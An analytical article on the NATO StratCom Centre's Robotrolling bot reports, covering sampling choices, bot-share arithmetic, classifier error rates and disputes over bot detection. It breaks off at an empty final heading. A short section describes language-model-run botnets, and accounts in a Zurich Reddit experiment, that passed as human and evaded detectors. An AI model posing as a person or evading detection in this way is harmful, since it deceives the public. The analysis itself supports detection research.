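# Robotrolling: the NATO StratCom Centre's Reports on Bots and Anonymous Accounts, 2017 to 2022

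## What the reports counted

Robotrolling was a series of short reports on automated and anonymous social media accounts, which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Latvia, issued between 2017 and 2022. For each issue, the Centre collected recent posts about NATO's military presence in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland and estimated what share came from bots. The posts came first from Twitter and later from the Russian network VKontakte (VK) as well. In these reports, a bot is any account that the Centre judged to be mainly automated. This includes newspaper feeds that post their own headlines, so the word is less negative here than it usually is in the press.

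### The Centre and the series

The Centre signs its work as NATO StratCom COE. NATO accredits it, but like the alliance's other centres of excellence, it is outside the NATO command structure, and its publications do not state NATO policy. *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges* (Bay, Bertolin and colleagues, 2019), a Centre report that Robotrolling's lead author co-wrote, carries a disclaimer saying so. Journalists did not always make this distinction. An early news story, bne IntelliNews' *Russian "bots" dominate Twitter discourse on Nato presence in Eastern Europe* (2017), introduced the first issue as "a report by the alliance".

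The subject was topical in 2017 because NATO troops were arriving in the Baltic states and Poland. NATO leaders had agreed the year before to station a multinational battlegroup in each of the four countries, led by Britain in Estonia, Canada in Latvia, Germany in Lithuania and the United States in Poland. The data in NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017. Issue 1* (2017) begin on 1 March 2017. English-language posts peaked in March and April, as Western soldiers reached the Baltic states, and Russian-language posts peaked in May and early June, during the largest exercises. NATO's Secretary General had declared the battlegroups fully operational by the period covered in NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017. Issue 2* (2017), August to October. The series therefore has no baseline from before the deployment, and it starts in months that the Centre soon came to regard as unusually busy.

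The Centre also wanted the numbers to have an effect. In the first issue it warned policy makers, journalists and analysts that anyone who measures Twitter activity without allowing for bots will get "junk statistics". It also blamed Twitter for policing Russian less well than English. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 4* (2018) expressed the hope that "quantifying the problem will focus minds on solving it". The figures therefore come from a body with a stake in the subject and a message for the platforms, though that is no reason to dismiss them.

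Rolf Fredheim led the work from the first issue to the last and was the only named author of the first four. John Gallacher joined him for NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 3* (2018), and Nora Biteniece and Belén Carrasco Rodríguez for NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2019. Issue 2* (2019). Kristina Van Sant was his regular co-author in 2020 and early 2021, and Martha Stolze worked with him on the final issue. The reports were brief, and library records list six pages for both the first issue and *Robotrolling 4/2020* (Fredheim and Van Sant, 2020). They opened with headline numbers and a summary, followed by a paragraph or two on each of the four countries and then the themes of the period. The back pages usually held a separate small study, on topics such as fake accounts for hire on Facebook or Twitter's removal of QAnon conspiracy accounts.

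The first issue covered six months. For more than three years after that, the Centre's issues covered a quarter each, up to the March 2021 issue, which covered November 2020 to January 2021. The schedule then slipped. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2022. Issue 1* (2022), the last issue before a successor series began that October, covers nearly seven months, from 1 August 2021 to 20 February 2022, and compares them with the previous six months.

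Fredheim and Stolze call that last issue their eighteenth, but a count by year gives seventeen: two for 2017, four each for 2018, 2019 and 2020, two for 2021 and one for 2022. Either there was a third issue in 2021 or they counted one too many. The findings don't depend on the number of issues, but the figure of eighteen may be wrong.

### Which posts got in

The Centre's Twitter sample included only original posts in Russian or English that mentioned NATO and at least one of the four host countries. It excluded retweets. Software then sorted the accounts that posted them into bots and others, with finer categories in later years.

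Each of these tests affects the result. The requirement to name a host country excludes most general talk about the alliance. During the Brussels summit of July 2018, NATO StratCom COE found that Russian-language users posted about NATO twice as much as in the weeks after the Skripal poisonings that spring. But they were writing about quarrels inside the alliance and hardly mentioned Poland or the Baltic states, so the sample for that month shows little activity.

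The language test excluded posts in Polish, Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian, and so most of what people in the host countries wrote to one another. Outsiders wrote much of the remaining material about these countries.

The headline figures exclude retweets, so they show who wrote posts but not whose posts spread. They omit any account that only retweets, however active it is. This gap matters because amplification is a large part of what people fear from bots. NATO StratCom COE observed that the QAnon accounts in its data mostly retweeted, sometimes in very large volumes. The Centre occasionally examined retweets in side studies.

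The first issue drew on 32,000 tweets from 11,600 accounts, and about a third of the tweets were in Russian. The Centre reported an average of 4.7 tweets per Russian-language user and 2.4 per English-language user. It also said that one in four users were Russian-language users, but those averages imply something nearer one in five. The second issue drew on 6,200 tweets from 3,500 accounts. Its period overlaps with the first, since both include August 2017.

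Only about 2,000 of those 6,200 tweets were in Russian, and the Centre then divided them by country. That left 350 mentions for Lithuania in three months, 68% of them from bots, or roughly 240 tweets. With so few posts, a single account can distort a result. The Centre reported that the largest spike on VK in the winter of 2020–21 came from one user who reposted the same incoherent message more than a hundred times. The message had nothing to do with the NATO deployment but was counted because it contained the Centre's search terms.

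The sample size also varies with the news. It reached 14,600 tweets in the quarter of the 2018 summit, more than double the quarter before, and fell to 6,800 in the next. In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine it was 57,700, most of them in English. A bot share from a summit quarter therefore covers a rather different group of accounts than one from a quiet winter.

The Centre warned readers about these limits more firmly over time. In the first issue, Fredheim cautioned that the sample would "not be perfectly representative" of Twitter and that other platforms might differ. Yet in that issue's summary he wrote that the polluted state of the NATO conversation "may be indicative of Twitter as a whole", because most of the bot activity was apolitical spam. The second issue stated outright that the sample does not represent Twitter. In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling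 2018. Issue 2* (2018), Fredheim went further, writing of the Russian-language posts that "in no way does this conversation mirror opinions of citizens".

The later position is right, and not only because the sample is small. A news headline about an exercise in Estonia will nearly always contain both "NATO" and "Estonia", while a person complaining about the same exercise may use neither word. The most common type of bot in the first issue copied and pasted headlines, so the keyword rule probably captures a higher proportion of bots than a random sample of Twitter would. The first issue's generalisation to all of Twitter therefore looks unsafe.

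The data are better suited to comparisons over time. NATO StratCom COE (2020) stated that the collection criteria had stayed consistent for more than three years, so any slant the keywords introduce should be similar from one issue to the next.

### VKontakte

VK is the largest social network in Russia, and Russian speakers use it across the former Soviet Union. It was also the largest in Ukraine until the Ukrainian government banned it in 2017. In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2019. Issue 1* (2019), Fredheim wrote that VK moderated hate speech lightly, had a reputation as a refuge for political extremists, and had owners close to the Kremlin. Re: Russia's *Bots On Russian Social Media* describes it as fully under the control of the Russian authorities. VK appealed strongly to researchers because it gave outsiders generous access to its data. Even so, Fredheim knew of no earlier attempt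 to estimate how many of its accounts were fake.

The series added VK in 2018 as a control. Bot activity on Twitter had dropped, and the Centre wanted to know whether Twitter's clean-up was the cause or there was just less news. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 1* (2018) therefore compared 73,000 VK posts with 81,000 Russian-language tweets, and included any that mentioned NATO, whether or not they also mentioned a host country. VK was under little pressure to remove bots. Discussion of NATO held steady there while bot posts on Twitter fell, and Fredheim attributed the fall to Twitter's clean-up. The test is sensible but loose, because he had not yet separated bots from people on VK.

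The first VK bot estimates came a year later. Much of the talk on VK happens in groups and on public pages, where posts appear under the group's name, so the Centre had to separate these from posts by individual accounts, which it had not needed to do for Twitter. Of the 10,100 VK posts in that issue, groups and pages had published 6,000 and individual accounts 4,100. The Centre calculated its bot shares using only the posts from individual accounts.

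In the second issue of 2019, NATO StratCom COE reported that posts in groups and other community spaces drew 93% of all views of VK material about the NATO presence. The VK bot shares therefore describe only individual timelines, which received about 7% of the views. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2020. Issue 1* (2020) reported that this figure had fallen to 2.5%.

The choice of denominator can also change a percentage considerably. The Centre's most striking VK statistic in early 2019 was that recognisably human accounts wrote only 14% of the messages, or some 1,400 posts. That total included posts by groups. The same 1,400 posts make up about a third of the 4,100 posts by individuals.

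VK totals are also hard to compare between issues. The Centre counted 10,100 posts in one quarter and 26,000 in the next, but called this a 20% increase. It must have revised the earlier figure or changed what it was counting.

### Two bot shares

Each issue gives two percentages for bots. The bot share of accounts is the percentage of active accounts in the sample that the Centre labelled as bots. The bot share of messages is the percentage of posts, excluding retweets, that those accounts wrote. The large numbers on the front page are shares of accounts, while the percentages for single countries, such as 87% for Estonia in the first issue, are shares of messages.

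The two differ whenever bots post more or less often than everyone else. In the first issue bots made up 70% of the accounts active in Russian and wrote 84% of the Russian-language messages. Other accounts were the remaining 30% and wrote the remaining 16%. To compare the average bot with the average other account, divide each side's messages by its accounts, and then divide one result by the other:

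(0.84 / 0.70) / (0.16 / 0.30) = 1.20 / 0.53 = 2.25

The average bot posted two and a quarter times as much as the average other account. Given a mean of 4.7 tweets per Russian-language user over six months, that is about 5.6 tweets per bot and 2.5 per other account. Both numbers are small, but they include only posts that name NATO and a host country. A bot may post hundreds of times a day on other matters.

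The same sum works for any pair of shares:

| Sample | Bot share of accounts | Bot share of messages | Posts per bot relative to other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter in Russian, March–August 2017 | 70% | 84% | 2.25 |
| Twitter in English, March–August 2017 | 28% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Twitter in Russian, November 2018–January 2019 | 34% | 37% | 1.1 |
| VK individual accounts, November 2018–January 2019 | 17% | 38% | 3.0 |

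Fredheim contrasted a few hyperactive English-language bots with a broader mass of Russian-language ones. The two rows for 2017 show a smaller proportion of bots on English-language Twitter, but the average bot was about equally active in both languages relative to the other accounts around it. These averages do not show whether a few English-language bots were exceptionally active.

How VK and Russian-language Twitter compare in the 2018–19 rows depends on which share a writer quotes. Bots posted a similar share of messages on both platforms, 38% on VK and 37% on Twitter (the Centre also printed 39% for Twitter in the same issue), but they made up twice as large a share of accounts on Twitter. This is because a small group of bots posted a great deal on VK, while Twitter had a larger group that posted about as much as other users.

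A reader who mistakes 84%, the bots' share of messages, for their share of accounts cuts the other accounts from 30% to 16%, and so nearly halves the apparent number of people in the conversation. Within days of the first issue, bne IntelliNews made the opposite error, reporting that bots produced "around a quarter" of English-language messages. They produced 46% of those messages from roughly a quarter of the accounts. The same story called these bots "traceable to Moscow", a claim the Centre had not made.

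Neither share is a count of bots, and either can rise while bot activity falls. NATO StratCom COE (2020) reported that between two quarters of 2020, Russian-language bots wrote 5% fewer tweets while all accounts together wrote 16% fewer, so the bot share of messages rose from 34% to 38%.

The same 2020 issue also revised the 70% used in the worked example. After changing its algorithm, the Centre put the bot share of Russian-language accounts for the first half of 2017 at 56%, but it gave no new share of messages. Combining the old 84% of messages with the new 56% of accounts would make the average bot more than four times as active as other accounts. That comparison would be invalid, because the two percentages rest on different decisions about which accounts were bots.

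## How accounts were labelled, and how reliable the labels were

The Centre used a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts accounts by patterns it has found in earlier ones. It referred readers to a three-page document, NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling FAQ* (2017), for the method. The FAQ explains that bots range from partly to fully automated, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a person or an algorithm runs an account. The Centre therefore looked for "bot-like activity", meaning anything that a computer could have done. If an account copied and pasted messages, it did not matter to the Centre whether a person or a program did it, because "in either case, it is an example of deception".

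The bot label can therefore cover people who behave like machines, as well as harmless newspaper feeds. The word often causes confusion in this field, and *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, a typology of bots, traces much of the misunderstanding between researchers, companies and governments to unclear basic concepts.

Some real people on VK post like bots. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) analysed pro-war posts there. Among the roughly one in three users who listed an occupation, state employees were 67% of those who copied and pasted such posts, 51% of those who wrote their own and 15% of those who wrote ordinary posts. A classifier that looks for repeated text could easily mistake these employees for bots. The investigation covers wartime posts, so it cannot show how many such people were in the Centre's earlier samples.

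### From two labels to five

Up to January 2018 the Centre sorted accounts into bots and humans. It introduced a finer scheme in the second issue of that year, because human-run accounts without a recognisable identity were taking up more of the conversation. In the fourth issue it extended the scheme to news media and institutions. By spring 2019 it used five types: recognisably human, anonymous but human-controlled, automated, institutional and news.

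The boundaries between these types are less clear than the list suggests. In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 3/2019* (2019), the Centre took every Russian-language account that its algorithm considered a bot and looked at what the account did. It found four groups:

- "Post-bots" posted plain text with headlines or links, and were the majority in 2017.
- "News-bots" included real outlets such as BBC Russian, which cross-posted articles from its website, but most of their messages promoted fringe or fake news sites.
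- "Mention-trolls" were fake accounts that only wrote messages at other users, often journalists or institutions.
- The remainder were hard-to-label accounts, including hybrids that an algorithm and a person ran together.

The issue counts BBC Russian, a news outlet, as a bot, but gives no rule for separating news accounts from news-bots. In the third issue of 2018, NATO StratCom COE put the bot share of Russian-language messages at 49%, and wrote that roughly 35% of messages came from bots that looked at first like private citizens, in addition to those from automated news accounts. If the 49% includes both, automated news made up about 14 percentage points of it, which gives an idea of how much the labelling of news accounts matters.

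NATO StratCom COE gave different labels to two groups of accounts that it described in nearly identical terms. In the first issue of 2018, it described accounts with random-looking names that had begun tweeting at a Russian television talk show in June 2017 and initially did nothing else. It judged most of them to be fake accounts run by humans. In 2019, it counted mention-trolls, which it said had emerged in the summer of 2017, as a type of automated account. The two groups may not be the same accounts.

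In spring 2019 the algorithm also reclassified some Russian-language bots as anonymous humans, which by itself lowered the bot share of accounts. Fredheim had already written in 2018 that anonymous accounts were either run by hand or "advanced enough to fool human observers". The anonymous category can therefore include well-made bots as well as real people who prefer not to give their names.

### The signals on VK

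The Centre was most specific about the signals it used to label accounts in the first issue of 2019, when it introduced its VK estimates. It divided individual VK accounts into recognisably human, anonymous and bot. It identified bots by posting patterns that suggested no human input. Anonymous accounts came in several varieties. Burner accounts were disposable personas with largely empty profiles and few friends, and were often very active in group discussions. Stolen or copied accounts had genuine but old content that stopped suddenly and was followed by impersonal posts. Troll accounts usually posted a lot of highly political material, had no verifiable personal information and seemed to have no genuine friends.

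Each of these signs has innocent explanations. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* warned against relying on single indicators, using an example from Bolivia in November 2019. Of 17,427 accounts that posted a hashtag denying there had been a coup, nearly 30% were created that month. That is suspicious, but a political crisis also leads real people to join Twitter. Combining several signs helps if they don't all have the same innocent cause.

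VK users sometimes say where they live. The Centre labelled 125,000 VK accounts that had mentioned NATO and compared them by stated place of residence. Of 13,200 accounts in Moscow, it labelled 60% human, 32% anonymous and 8% bots. Of 8,300 in Ukraine, it labelled 47% human, 45% anonymous and 8% bots. Fredheim conceded that "possibly large errors" were inevitable, but argued that they would be similar everywhere, so the comparison would still be valid.

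That assumption is doubtful. Ukraine had banned VK in 2017 and was at war with Russian-backed forces. Ukrainians who stayed on the network had good reasons to empty their profiles, and those who left would have abandoned accounts that were then easier to steal. Fredheim himself noted that people in a conflict zone may prefer anonymity. The difference in anonymous accounts is probably real, but it is weak evidence of a difference in fake ones.

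### What the Centre did not publish

The issues from 2017 to 2019 contain no full list of the features the classifier used, no account of who labelled the training examples or how many there were, no false positive rate, no code and no list of the accounts in each category. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the classification or check a sample of the supposed bots. The Centre could have estimated an error rate with fairly little work. For a small Facebook study in 2019, it sorted commenters into the same five types by hand because Facebook restricted automated data collection. If it had also hand-sorted a random sample of its Twitter accounts, it could have shown readers, at least roughly, how often those labels matched the algorithm's.

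One press report, GovInsider's *How NATO fights fake news*, seems to fill part of the gap. It is based on an interview with the Centre's former deputy director, Aivar Jaeski, and says the Centre's coders use "a 'Botometer'" to estimate whether an account is a bot. Botometer is the name of a well-known Indiana University tool that scored Twitter accounts on how automated they looked, but the article does not mention Indiana, and the word appears in the reporter's text, not in a quotation from Jaeski.

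The Centre's wording suggests that it used a classifier separate from Botometer. In the first issue, NATO StratCom COE called its findings "broadly in line" with publications from Indiana and Oxford, which would be an odd way to describe results from Indiana's own tool. It later compared its approach to the Swedish Defence Research Agency's machine-learning method, but warned that differences in model design made the two sets of estimates hard to compare. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2020) still credited the labels to "our algorithm". Botometer also did not cover VK or sort accounts into five types. The Centre may have consulted Botometer at some stage, but there is very little evidence that Robotrolling's figures are Botometer scores.

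### The Centre's own checks

The Centre had one chance to test its labels against outside information. In 2018 Twitter released lists of accounts that it had tied to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company often called the troll factory. Twenty-six of them had posted about NATO in the Baltic states or Poland. The classifier had labelled 21 of these as Russian-language bots (including four news-bots), three as English-language bots and two as anonymous humans. The Centre reported that its algorithm had "correctly identified" 24 of the 26.

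That is a detection rate of 92%. With so few accounts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 76% to 98%, and even this is too narrow if the accounts were run as a group and behaved alike. They were also fairly easy to detect, because the classifier tended to label accounts that mostly shared news links as bots. In the Centre's wider analysis of IRA material, 90% of Russian-language tweets linked to outside sites and only 6% mentioned another user.

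"Correctly" also overstates the result. Twitter had established who was behind the accounts, but not that software was running them, and the IRA was known for employing people to post. Some of the 24 accounts counted as correct may have been human trolls wrongly labelled as bots, and the two counted as misses may have been labelled correctly. The check does show that the classifier rarely mistook this kind of IRA account for an ordinary citizen, but not how often it mistook ordinary citizens for bots, because the test didn't include any.

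In the fourth issue of 2018, the Centre made a second check by examining about 900 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter between May and October. Two thirds of them tweeted mainly in English, and together the 900 had written 2,900 tweets, or 13% of the sample for those months. The Centre labelled most of them as disposable anonymous accounts run by people, though Fredheim had expected most to be bots. Thousands of accounts that the Centre considered spam bots were still on Twitter, but many had been inactive since 2017.

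Fredheim treated this as evidence about how Twitter dealt with accounts. He reported that accounts deleted in 2018 had posted 6,500 messages on average, down from at least 12,000 for those deleted in 2017. He also reported that Twitter was slower to act against Russian-language accounts. Among accounts labelled human, the Russian-language ones had posted 7,000 times before deletion, compared with 5,000 for the English-language ones.

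The same result could also mean that the classifier mislabelled accounts. If Twitter removed many of the 900 for automation, the classifier had missed them. If some of the surviving "spam bots" were dull but genuine users, it had wrongly flagged them. Or both sets of judgements could be sound, since Twitter also removed people for abuse and tolerated some automation, and some users left on their own. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the Centre's own labels are the only evidence of which accounts were bots.

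### What errors do to the percentages

Two error rates determine how far a published bot share is from the true one. Sensitivity is the proportion of real bots that the classifier catches. Specificity is the proportion of other accounts that it correctly leaves alone, so the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. The observed share is made up of the bots it catches and the genuine accounts it wrongly flags:

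observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging gives the true share:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The issues give neither rate for the series as a whole, but suppose for illustration that both are 90%. The 70% that the Centre first published for Russian-language accounts in 2017 then becomes (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 75%, and the 14% it published for English-language accounts in summer 2018 becomes (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%. A published 9% becomes slightly negative, so false positives alone could account for all of it.

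| Published bot share of accounts | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | Sensitivity 70%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (Russian, 2017) | 75% | 76% | 100% |
| 28% (English, 2017) | 23% | 27% | 35% |
| 14% (English, summer 2018) | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 9% (example) | below zero | 5% | 6% |

The high Russian figure depends mainly on how many bots the classifier missed, while the low English figures depend mainly on how many people it wrongly flagged as bots. If it classified 90% of bots and 90% of people correctly, false positives would make up fewer than one in 25 of the accounts behind the 70% figure, but about two in three of those behind the 14% figure.

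A low published bot share also limits how high the false positive rate can have been. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of genuine accounts will produce a bot share of about 10% or more even where there are no bots. In mid-2019 the Centre put the bot share of English-language accounts at 11%, so its false positive rate for English can hardly have been much above 11%. The Russian-language figure was 30%, which allows for a much higher false positive rate.

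A worse classifier for Russian probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the languages in 2017. Suppose the true share of bots was 23% in both languages and the classifier caught 90% of them. To report 70% for Russian, it would also have had to flag about 64% of genuine Russian-language accounts, which is a very high error rate. The smaller gaps in later years are easier to explain this way.

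The formula applies to shares of accounts. For shares of messages, the error rates that matter are those for the accounts that post most. These rates could well be higher, because a person who posts all day looks more like a bot.

### The academic dispute over bot detection

Researchers have argued mostly about Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, collected its scores over three months for 4,134 English- and German-language accounts already known to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially in German, and individual accounts' scores moved back and forth across the cut-off between human and bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that many studies had unknowingly counted large numbers of people as bots.

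For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They found no social bots among them, and most of the accounts belonged to people using Twitter in ordinary ways.

Botometer's developers, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, answered some of this criticism in *Botometer 101* (2022). They recommended checking results by hand and comparing the whole spread of scores between groups of accounts, instead of just counting the accounts above a cut-off. The advice is sensible, but in giving it they also conceded that the tool was least reliable in its most common use, producing a headline percentage of bots.

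Errors in bot detection may start with the training data. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, Hays and colleagues (2023) tested very simple decision rules on the public datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors. On most of them, a few yes-or-no questions did nearly as well as the best detectors. Detectors trained on these datasets did poorly on others. Their near-perfect scores had come mainly from some obvious quirk shared by the bots in each dataset.

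Only some of these criticisms apply to Robotrolling. Botometer's error rates are specific to that tool. Gallwitz and Kreil's finding also transfers poorly, because the Centre counts an automated headline feed as a bot, while they do not count it as a social bot. The Hays critique applies directly only if the Centre trained its classifier on the public datasets, and the issues do not specify whether it did. But the basic objection does apply, because the Centre published percentages without showing how often its classifier flagged real people. The finding on language also matters, since every issue includes a comparison between Russian and English. Stoica makes a similar point about regions in *Adapting Bot Detection Models for Romania's Disinformation Ecosystem*, writing that detection models often miss local features.

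The best outside comparison is a classifier built for Russian and described in *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter* (2017). Stukal, Sanovich, Bonneau and Tucker trained human coders to label accounts, then trained software on those labels. According to Inside Science, 50 coders found roughly 250 bots among about a thousand accounts and agreed closely with one another. They could all have shared the same wrong idea of what a bot looks like, but their agreement is still more evidence than the Centre offered for its own labels. The team applied the software to tweets about Russian politics from February 2014 to December 2015 and found that bots wrote more than half of them on most days. The topic and years differ from Robotrolling's, so this does not confirm the 84% of messages that the Centre reported for 2017, but it makes it quite believable that most messages in a Russian-language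 conversation could be automated.

### Accounts run by language models

These disputes concern mostly crude bots. Language models can write a new message each time, avoiding the copied text that exposed many older bots. In *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's stock refusals. Existing detectors of AI-written text could not distinguish the accounts from human ones.

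Human judgement can also be unreliable. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum. The experiment drew heavy criticism because the participants had not consented. The researchers reported that users had never raised the possibility that the accounts were AI. If people can't spot such accounts, human labels are a poor basis for training a classifier.

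Some bot detectors now use accounts' behaviour instead of their profile data. INACH, an international network against online hate, first used a classifier trained on account data, but its data suppliers stopped providing profile information. INACH's *Detecting the Undetectable* describes the replacement, adopted in 2025, which measures entropy, or how unpredictable an account's behaviour is. This method works across languages and platforms. Operators can respond by making their posting times irregular, or by using many accounts that each post only once or twice.

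Others look for groups of accounts. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, studied 13.7 million comments on 13 Telegram channels and detected propaganda accounts by looking for messages that they repeat from one another. Swisstech's *Unmasking Propaganda on Messaging Apps* says their detector was 97.6% accurate from a single comment, well above human moderators. But the system classified only 1.8% of all comments as propaganda. On material like that, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the time, so the accuracy figure means little without separate error rates for propaganda and ordinary comments.

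Repetition may not remain a useful clue. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) warned of coordinated AI accounts that keep stable identities and adapt what they write to each community. The article makes forecasts and proposals but does not test detectors. Such an account would have a filled-in profile, plausible friends and original posts, so it would probably pass as recognisably human by the signals the Centre described for VK.

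## What the figures showed from 2017 to 2022

Bots wrote 84% of the Russian-language tweets in the Centre's first sample and 30% of those in its last. Their share of English-language tweets fell from 46% to 12%. The table gives the bot shares in both languages for each issue, with VK from 2019.

| Issue | Period | Russian tweets | Russian accounts | English tweets | English accounts | VK posts | VK accounts |
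|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2017 | Mar–Aug 2017 | 84% | 70% | 46% | 28% | – | – |
| 2/2017 | Aug–Oct 2017 | 70% | 60% | 52% | 39% | – | – |
| 1/2018 | Nov 2017–Jan 2018 | 55% | 42% | 31% | 24% | – | – |
| 2/2018 | Feb–Apr 2018 | 54% | 38% | 21% | 16% | – | – |
| 3/2018 | May–Jul 2018 | 49% | 36% | 19% | 14% | – | – |
| 4/2018 | Aug–Oct 2018 | 46% | 30% | 17% | 12% | – | – |
| 1/2019 | Nov 2018–Jan 2019 | 37% or 39% | 34% | 13% | 12% | 38% | 17% |
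| 2/2019 | Feb–Apr 2019 | 43% | 29% | 17% | 11% | 35% | 17% |
| 3/2019 | May–Jul 2019 | 55% | 30% | 17% | 11% | – | 23% |
| 4/2019 | Aug–Oct 2019 | 43% | – | 12% | – | – | nearly 25% |
| 1/2020 | Nov 2019–Jan 2020 | 38% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 35% | 21% |
| 2/2020 | Feb–Apr 2020 | 34% | 22% | 12% | 10% | – | 22% |
| 3/2020 | May–Jul 2020 | 38% | 26% | – | 9% | 41% | 26% |
| 4/2020 | Aug–Oct 2020 | 21% | 15% | 9% | 8% | about 31% | 19% |
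| 1/2021 | Nov 2020–Jan 2021 | 27% | 19% | 8% | 6% | about 34% | 22% |
| 2/2021 | Feb–Jul 2021 | 36% | – | 13% | 11% | – | 24% |
| 1/2022 | Aug 2021–20 Feb 2022 | 30% | 14% | 12% | 9% | 15% | 21% |

Most of the figures for 4/2019 and 2/2021 come from the issues that followed, in which the Centre repeated only some of the shares. The two VK shares marked "about" are calculated from post counts the Centre gave in early 2021. Bots wrote 3,700 of nearly 12,000 posts in one quarter and 2,600 of 7,600 in the next.

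The final VK figure of 15% probably has a different denominator from the earlier figures. The Centre's VK total jumped from 7,600 posts in a quarter to 58,000 in the following half-year, which suggests that the Centre had started counting posts by groups. If individual accounts still wrote about 40% of all posts, as in 2019, then 15% of all posts would be about 38% of individual posts, which is close to the earlier figures.

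The number of bot tweets sometimes rose while the bot share fell. Multiplying the Centre's tweet counts by its shares gives about 900 Russian-language bot tweets in the winter of 2017–18 and about 1,650 in the quarter of the 2018 summit. The bot share fell from 55% to 49% between those quarters because other accounts' output grew faster. Bot tweets had still dropped in number from 2017, when the first issue's figures imply there were about 9,000 in six months.

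### Whether the issues can be compared

The Centre kept the same search terms but repeatedly changed its classifier, and it only sometimes told readers how the changes affected older figures. In a footnote to the second issue, it acknowledged that it had under-reported English-language bots in the first, and it raised their share of accounts for the earlier months from 28% to 36%. With that correction, the increase to 39% in the second issue is three percentage points rather than 11.

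The figures for early 2019 are less consistent. NATO StratCom COE put the Russian message share for February to April at 43%, up seven points, which implies 36% for the previous quarter. But it had printed 37% and 39% for that quarter. It also reported 45% growth in Russian-language tweets, while its own counts for the two quarters give about 80%. One issue later, it gave the February to April share as 47%, without explanation. The rise to 55% that summer was therefore either 12 points or eight, depending on which figure is used. There is also a break in the account share series that spring, when the algorithm moved some bots to the anonymous category.

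In early 2020, NATO StratCom COE called 38% the lowest Russian bot activity so far and said the previous quarter's 43% had itself been a record low. Neither claim fits the 37% and 39% it had published a year earlier. An unannounced upward revision of the older figures, like the one from 43% to 47%, would explain both claims. The Centre also misleadingly described a drastic reduction in bot messaging, while adding that the absolute number of bot posts had increased.

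Some contradictions are harder to reconcile. In the summary of its late 2019 issue, NATO StratCom COE called English-language bot activity unchanged, although the published share went from 17% to 12%. It also reported no increase in English-language activity for February to July 2021, but the final issue's figures imply about 730 English bot tweets per quarter in that period, against 420 at most in the quarter before. In spring 2020, it reported that the number of bot accounts on VK had fallen by 55%, while their share of accounts rose from 21% to 22%. For both to be true, the total number of VK accounts must also have fallen by more than half, in a quarter when posts fell by only 15%.

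Differences of four or five points between neighbouring issues are therefore no larger than the Centre's own corrections, so they aren't good evidence of a real change. The evidence for the long decline is stronger. The 2020 issue that revised the Russian-language account share for early 2017 to 56% also gives 26% for its own quarter, a fall of about half. That is a smaller fall than the printed 70% would suggest, but it is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison.

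In a Facebook case study from early 2020, the Centre found commercial fake accounts promoting rival politicians at the same time, with Ukraine's 2019 elections as the main target. The PDFs of several later issues, including the 2022 file, still contain the text of this study, but it is not a new finding.

### Spam and politics in 2017

In the first issue, NATO StratCom COE judged the vast majority of bot activity to be apolitical spam and found no large coordinated campaigns. Some accounts copied headlines, some used commercial services that post new articles automatically, and others posed as news outlets that did not exist and plagiarised real ones. Posts with hashtags such as #news almost always came from bots. Fredheim looked for hashtag flooding, a known tactic in which accounts bury an inconvenient topic under junk posts, but did not find it.

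"Apolitical" describes these bots' motive more than their effect. The Russian state controls most Russian media directly or indirectly, so a bot that copies headlines to earn money from clicks still spreads the state's version of events. Some of the spam also had a political owner. In June 2020 Twitter released data on a network connected to Current Policy, a website that it tied to state-backed propaganda within Russia. NATO StratCom COE compared the data with its own collection and found many accounts it had already recorded, which had been most active in 2017. The busiest accounts had used one of those commercial posting services and would have looked much like the ordinary headline bots in the first issue.

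The Centre did try to estimate the political part. In the second issue it attributed 5–15% of Twitter messages about NATO troops in Latvia and Estonia to politicised bots. It reached the figure indirectly, by asking how the data would look if all the bots were indiscriminate. Such bots should be spread evenly across countries and should not care much about the month. The data departed from this in several ways:

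- Bots wrote 87% of Russian-language messages about Estonia and 85% about Latvia in the first issue, against 81% for Lithuania and 80% for Poland.
- The proportion was about ten points higher in March–July 2017 than in August–October, in all four countries.
- Accounts that otherwise posted about dating, loans or astrology, and looked available for hire, were more active in the earlier period and favoured Latvia and Estonia.

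The Centre gave no formula for turning these gaps into its estimate of 5–15%. It may have added them, since the country gap is about five points and the gap over time about ten, which together give roughly the top of the range. Latvia and Estonia have large Russian-speaking populations and might attract more Russian-language news for that reason alone. The drop after July could reflect fewer exercises or Twitter's removal of bots, and the Centre soon favoured the second explanation for the falls that followed. The estimate is best treated as an informed judgement, and even at its upper end, politics does not explain most of the bot traffic.

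### Why the bot share fell

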